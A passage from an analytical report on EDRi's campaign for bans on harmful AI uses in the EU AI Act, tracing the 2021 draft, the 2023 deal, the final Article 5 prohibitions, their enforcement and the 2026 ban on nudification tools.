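- AI in migration control that undermines the right to claim asylum. Examples are software that decides who is eligible for asylum, and forecasts of migration that authorities use to stop people from reaching the EU.
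- Invasive monitoring and algorithmic management of workers and students.
- AI that sorts people by sensitive or protected characteristics, such as religion, disability or gender identity, on the basis of their bodies or behaviour.
- Emotion recognition, for any purpose.
- AI that amounts to mass surveillance.

The list differs from the seven bans of 2020. The ban on emotion recognition is wider because it is no longer limited to essential services. The migration ban now depends mostly on a system's purpose, so software that predicts queues at passport control would stay legal. The proposed ban on mass surveillance is the least precise. EDRi had criticised the Commission for vague wording, but its own definition of mass surveillance included the "potential for surveillance" of part of a population, which could describe any network of cameras.

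The reach of these bans also depended on the definition of AI. EDRi had asked for a narrow definition in 2020, but in 2021 it welcomed the Commission's broad one because it brought more harmful systems under the law. The Council of the European Union paper shows that Italy wanted to restrict the definition to machine learning and "self-running algorithms". Under that definition, a welfare office that scored people with a simple formula written by its staff might have escaped every ban.

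Lawmakers could not foresee every harmful use, so EDRi wanted a procedure for adding bans later. The draft let the Commission add high-risk uses within fixed areas, using set criteria, but it gave no such power to add to the bans in Article 5 and no general test of what makes a risk unacceptable. Chander told Chen that the right to take part in these decisions would be "a key battleground", because the unelected Commission had drawn up both lists and would alone control additions to the high-risk list. The Parliament and the Council still had to approve the original lists, so her objection applies mainly to later changes.

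EDRi suggested three possible criteria for new bans: the effect on fundamental rights, imbalances of power, and whether people can contest the use. These criteria do not distinguish uses that should be banned from uses that are high-risk. Software that decides on welfare benefits, for example, meets all three, although safeguards could reduce much of the harm it does. EDRi also wanted a more representative European AI Board to add the new bans. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and the Council, and banning a whole class of technology is arguably one of those elements.

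The omissions mattered more because the draft might also have prevented stricter national laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read it as maximum harmonisation, meaning that member states may not add requirements within its scope. Under the Commission's text, countries may not restrict AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". If their reading is right, a national parliament that wanted to ban predictive policing might have been unable to do so.

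### Can better data repair predictive policing?

The draft classed predictive policing as high-risk, so developers would have to use good data and check it for bias. Chander thought this would not be enough and wanted predictive policing banned. She told Chen that police forces already watch some communities more closely than others, and that "there is no way you can make a technical tweak" that stops the software from producing discriminatory results.

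Part of the problem with predictive policing is that the police find more crime where they look for it. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 records in A and 40 in B. The police now send out 100 patrols, and each records one offence in whichever district it visits. If the software divides the patrols in proportion to the records, 60 go to A and 40 to B, and A still has 60% of the records despite having only half the crime. If the software sends every patrol to the district with more records, A's share rises to 80%.

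Ensign and colleagues studied this problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their mathematical model, even a small real difference in crime can eventually draw nearly all patrols to one district. They also proposed a correction in which the software keeps each new record with a probability equal to the other district's share of the records, so it discards a larger share of records from the district that police patrol most. In the example, it keeps 40% of the 60 new records from A and 60% of the 40 from B, which makes 24 from each.

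| How the software uses the records | New records kept, A and B | Total, A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow the records | 60 and 40 | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| All patrols go to A | 100 and 0 | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Patrols follow the records, with the correction | 24 and 24 | 84 and 64 | 57% |

If the police repeat the last procedure, A's share falls towards 50%, the correct figure. Chander was therefore wrong to rule out every technical remedy, because this one removes the error caused by unequal numbers of patrols.

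It does not remove errors that come from how officers behave on patrol, so this part of Chander's argument still holds. Suppose officers record every offence they see in A but let half of the offenders in B go with a warning. The 40 patrols in B then produce 20 records, of which the software keeps 12, against 24 from A. With repetition, the software will estimate that A has twice as much crime as B. Correcting this would require knowing how many offences officers in B left unrecorded, which the police data do not show. Reports from residents may help with burglary, but residents rarely report offences such as drug possession.

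A biased forecast is not automatically a reason for a ban, however, since a police commander who plans patrols from the same records will repeat the bias without software. EDRi answered that AI makes discriminatory patterns harder to challenge by giving them a "false objectivity". This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing districts where the police use such software with similar districts where they do not. EDRi also argued that forecasts about individuals undermine the presumption of innocence, an argument that does not depend on the quality of the data.

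Chander told Chen that many of the uses on the high-risk list should be banned and that safeguards might fix others, but said she had not researched every use in detail.

### Self-assessment and redress

The case for banning a high-risk use depends partly on how well the high-risk rules would work. For most of these uses, the draft let providers check their own compliance. EDRi's *EU’s AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021) quotes Chander as objecting that this gave too much room for self-regulation "by companies profiting from AI". The European Commission defended internal checks by saying that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The draft required outside assessment for remote biometric identification, but EDRi pointed out that a provider could avoid even this by following official technical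 standards.

Weak checks are mainly an argument for stronger checks, and both Chander and the data protection authorities asked for outside assessment. EDRi's example of facial recognition in a shopping centre supports bans more directly, because a system that passed such an assessment would still identify every shopper.

The draft also gave people no way to complain to an authority or seek compensation when a system harmed them. The EDPB-EDPS opinion called the absence of the affected individual from the text a "blind spot", and EDRi asked for individual and collective redress against all AI systems. Lawmakers could add these remedies without banning anything, but these remedies work only for people who know what has happened to them. EDRi wanted the police to tell suspects after an investigation if it had involved certain kinds of AI, such as emotion recognition, but people whose faces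 the police scanned without finding a match would still never find out.

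## What the EU banned, from the 2021 negotiations to December 2026

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission published its draft, 114 organisations told the Parliament and the Council how to change it. EDRi had written their statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), with nine others, including Access Now and the criminal justice organisation Fair Trials. The 114 organisations asked for bans on emotion recognition, on AI that police and courts use to predict crimes, and on immigration profiling that restricts the right to seek asylum. They also wanted to ban biometric categorisation by protected characteristics and "AI physiognomy", which infers people's character or beliefs from their bodies. They did not ask for two bans that Chander had called for in 2020, on autonomous weapons and on AI that alone decides on access to public services.

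The signatories also repeated EDRi's requests to extend the ban on social scoring to companies and to remove the exceptions and gaps from the ban on biometric identification. They gave a new reason for removing the requirement of physical or psychological harm from the bans on manipulation. They argued that manipulative software undermines people's autonomy, which is "in itself an impermissible harm". Without that requirement, the law would need a clear line between distorting a decision and merely influencing it, as every advertisement does.

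According to Statewatch's *EU* (2021), interior ministries were trying to loosen the rules so that private companies could run biometric identification systems on behalf of the police.

### What Parliament won and lost

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling*, 2023). It accepted most of the bans the coalition had called for, but not the one on immigration profiling. EDRi called the result "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" in a statement republished by EUbusiness (2023).

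The negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) names exceptions for law enforcement and national security as one of two issues that had stalled them. Compared with the list in the Benton Institute's *European Parliament takes steps towards regulation of artificial intelligence*, Parliament gave up a great deal:

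- Live biometric identification. Parliament wanted a ban without exceptions, but the police kept three.
- Identification from recordings. Parliament would have allowed it only for prosecuting serious crimes, with a judge's approval. Article 5 does not cover it at all.
- Emotion recognition. Parliament's ban included the police and border guards. The final one applies only in workplaces and education.
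- Predictive policing. Parliament's ban included forecasts based on location or past offences. The final one applies only to some forecasts about individuals.

All four concessions preserved uses that governments might want for their own police or border authorities. The bans on uses by employers, schools and companies remained more intact.

Governments defended the biometric exceptions largely as von der Leyen had in 2021, by citing missing children and terrorist attacks. They also had a reasonable argument for limiting the ban on crime prediction, because detectives may use software to assess evidence against someone the facts already connect to a crime. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who opened the press conference on the deal, said it contained "no loopholes" undermining fundamental rights. Access Now's *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal* rejects that claim.

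The next day, in EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), Chander acknowledged "some limited gains for human rights" but called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Her colleague Jakubowska said the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. This is only partly right, because the Act does not itself authorise any police force to scan faces. A country must first pass its own law, and the Act limits what that law may permit. But a government that wants such a law can now cite a list of purposes the EU has approved.

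### The seven bans of 2020 and the law today

The final Act of 2024 kept the draft's four bans in altered form and added four more. The table compares the seven bans Chander called for with the current text of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Ban proposed in June 2020 | Draft of April 2021 | Article 5 in December 2026 | What remains allowed |
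|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public | Ban on live identification by police, with three exceptions | The same ban with narrower exceptions, and a ban on untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Live identification under the exceptions; identification from recordings; use by companies, within data protection law |
| AI alone deciding on essential public services | No ban | No ban | Automated decisions, within other laws |
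| Reading emotions and sensitive traits in essential services | No ban | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education; ban on inferring six kinds of sensitive trait from biometric data | Emotion recognition elsewhere, or for medical or safety reasons; inferring other traits; categorisation by police |
| Predictive policing | No ban | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality | Forecasts about places; forecasts about people that also use other facts |
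| AI at borders and tests on marginalised groups | No ban | No specific ban | Lie detectors, risk profiles and migration forecasts |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Military AI outside the law | Military, defence and national security AI outside the law | All such weapons, as far as the Act is concerned |
| General scoring of people | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone, if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Scores used fairly and in a related context, such as credit ratings |

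The ban on social scoring comes closest to what EDRi wanted. It covers companies and no longer uses the word "trustworthiness". A system like SyRI might now be illegal, since it used housing and tax records to decide whom to investigate for benefit fraud, and a court could find that those records came from unrelated contexts.

The ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime applies only to forecasts based "solely" on profiling. Software that ranks residents by age, address and family background to predict who will commit a burglary is illegal. If the police add a verified fact about each person's conduct, they can argue that the forecast no longer rests on profiling alone. The ban does not cover software that sends patrols to districts according to past crime records, because it makes no forecast about a person. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society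 on the AI Act deal*, Fair Trials objected to this omission because police forces across Europe widely use such systems.

Apart from education, the ban on emotion recognition covers almost none of the essential services that Chander had in mind. A benefits office may still judge applicants' honesty by their voices, and a border force may still use a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's, although both would have to follow other laws. The ban stops employers from monitoring the mood of staff through their faces, but it probably doesn't cover software that judges mood from the wording of emails, because the Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data.

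The Act bans biometric categorisation that infers people's race, their religious or philosophical beliefs, their politics, whether they belong to a trade union, their sexual orientation or their sex life. The list omits disability and gender identity, which EDRi had wanted to include. The ban also does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

The ban on scraping is aimed at companies such as Clearview AI. It forbids AI that builds or expands a face database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage. It does not expressly forbid police from searching an existing database.

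The rules on live identification are stricter than in the draft. The police may use it to look for a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, and is on a shorter list that leaves out swindling and forgery. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. In an emergency they can start without a judge's approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person. EDRi objected that cameras looking for one person scan everyone, and these limits don't change that.

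Lawmakers also changed the bans on manipulation to require "significant harm" of any kind, instead of physical or psychological harm, and to cover people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The betting site that targets customers with dementia could therefore break the law even if those customers lost only money, provided they lost enough. An influence counts as manipulation only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, which helps distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising.

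The 2021 draft excluded only military AI, but the final Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, whether a public authority or a company runs them. A government could therefore install live facial recognition for its intelligence service without any of the limits in Article 5. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but the Court of Justice has ruled that a government does not escape EU law merely by invoking it, so this exclusion could lead to litigation.

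### Verdicts on the final Act

EDRi and its allies published a joint assessment on 3 April 2024, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They welcomed the partial bans as an "important signal" that the EU was prepared to draw red lines, but warned that the loopholes might make some biometric surveillance and discrimination look legitimate. They criticised the Act most strongly on migration, where they believed none of the bans meaningfully applies. Forecasts that authorities use to stop migrants are not even on the high-risk list, and the EU's large migration databases do not have to comply with the Act until 2030. The assessment wrongly describes the ban on biometric categorisation as limited to workplaces and schools, a limit that does not appear in the legal text.

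The assessment ends with thanks to Chander for leading the group for three years. By then she had moved to the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, which had signed the 2021 statement. She spoke for Equinox in June 2024 at *We're not done yet*, a session on organising around the Act's implementation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more favourable. It described the bans as a common floor for human rights and urged national governments to go further. The Act clearly allows countries to pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification and to give workers more protection from their employers' use of AI. It is less certain whether a country may also ban the sale of other systems that the Act permits.

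Other critics thought the Act too strict. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in its *EU Clinches Deal on Landmark AI Act* (2023) that lawmakers should have paused until they understood what they were regulating, because "fixing technology is usually much easier than fixing bad laws". Truthout's *EU’s AI Act Falls Short* reports that Andreas Liebl, who runs the German company AppliedAI Initiative, expected some innovations to become impossible or uneconomic. Both were talking about the Act as a whole, and neither gave an example of a valuable product that Article 5 forbids, which they would need to argue against the bans in particular.

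### How much the campaign changed

The open letter of January 2021 can hardly explain why the Commission added bans to its plan, because the leaked draft that contained them dates from the same month and officials must have been working on it earlier. EDRi's consultation response and Chander's paper of June 2020 came early enough to have had some influence. But the leaked draft also listed manipulation, which Chander had not proposed banning, so the Commission cannot simply have copied her list.

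The campaign has a better claim to credit for the changes that Parliament made. Parliament extended the ban on social scoring to companies and added bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and crime prediction, all of which the coalition had requested in 2021. The only evidence of the campaign's influence is that its demands match the result. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for several of the same bans in June 2021, and members of Parliament may have given more weight to these authorities, which enforce the law. In their April 2024 assessment, Amnesty International, EDRi and their allies claimed to have persuaded lawmakers to require impact assessments for high-risk systems and to make public authorities register the systems they use, but did not claim to have caused the bans.

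The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a member of the coalition, wrote in EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) that companies, police and security services had "great influence", while groups defending fundamental rights had little access, particularly to the Council and the final talks. The Center was disappointed with the outcome and is not a neutral source, but the outcome is consistent with its account. The coalition won most where a ban restricted employers and companies, and least where it would have restricted the police, border guards and intelligence services.

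### The bans in force

The eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding and notes that Article 5 must be applied case by case. That weakens one advantage of a red line, since someone must still decide whether harm is "significant" or a forecast rests "solely" on profiling.

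Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much its authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force may face a much smaller fine or none.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to prohibit Pride marches and the police to identify participants with facial recognition. Under the Act's ban on live identification, it would be illegal to scan the crowd live to fine people for attending a prohibited march, because attending one is not among the serious offences listed in the Act. Article 5 does not apply if officers photograph the marchers and compare the pictures with a database days later, which is the gap that EDRi had warned of in 2021. The Act does not say how much time must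 pass before identification stops counting as live.

About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. It also described enforcement as highly scattered, with different authorities in one country sometimes responsible for different bans. Companies may have withdrawn illegal products voluntarily without this appearing in the public record. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 MEPs warned in late November 2026 that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the newest ban.

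### The AI Omnibus and the ban on nudification

That newest ban came from the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including children. Spain then proposed a ban on such systems. The Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) collects governments' comments from February. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the proposal's aim, but Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the package and "reduce predictability" for companies. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

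The ban covers AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Deployers may not use any AI system for this purpose, and providers may not sell a system intended for it. A provider of a general image generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including filters and training the system to refuse.

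In EDRi's terms, the ban on deliberately making these images is a red line, because no safeguard makes it legal. The rule for general image generators is closer to a high-risk requirement, because a provider with good enough filters may sell the product. This division seems sensible, since general image generators have many harmless uses.

EDRi and eight other organisations nevertheless urged Parliament to reject the whole package. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they called the harms "real and severe" but feared the ban on intimate images was too broad and could lead companies to remove lawful sexual content and health information. They also objected to the procedure, because the Act already requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, and they thought any new ban should be proposed through that review, with proper consultation. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs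 who led the negotiations for Parliament, said he was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban, which would take effect before the end of the year. A separate proposal would probably have taken longer.

Their objection to the delays is stronger. The package postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 for systems they already use. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. But lawmakers had refused to ban emotion recognition by the police, or identification from recordings, on the understanding that high-risk rules would make these uses acceptable. Until those rules apply, the police can use such systems without the safeguards that lawmakers chose instead of the ban EDRi wanted.

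EDRi and its allies also asked why lawmakers had added this ban and left older gaps open. Border guards may still use emotion recognition on migrants, and European companies may still export systems they cannot legally sell in the EU. The organisations blamed a "selective recognition of harms" that depends on political and media attention. The timing supports them, since governments and Parliament agreed on the new ban within months of the Grok scandal, whereas EDRi had been asking for bans on AI at the border since 2020.
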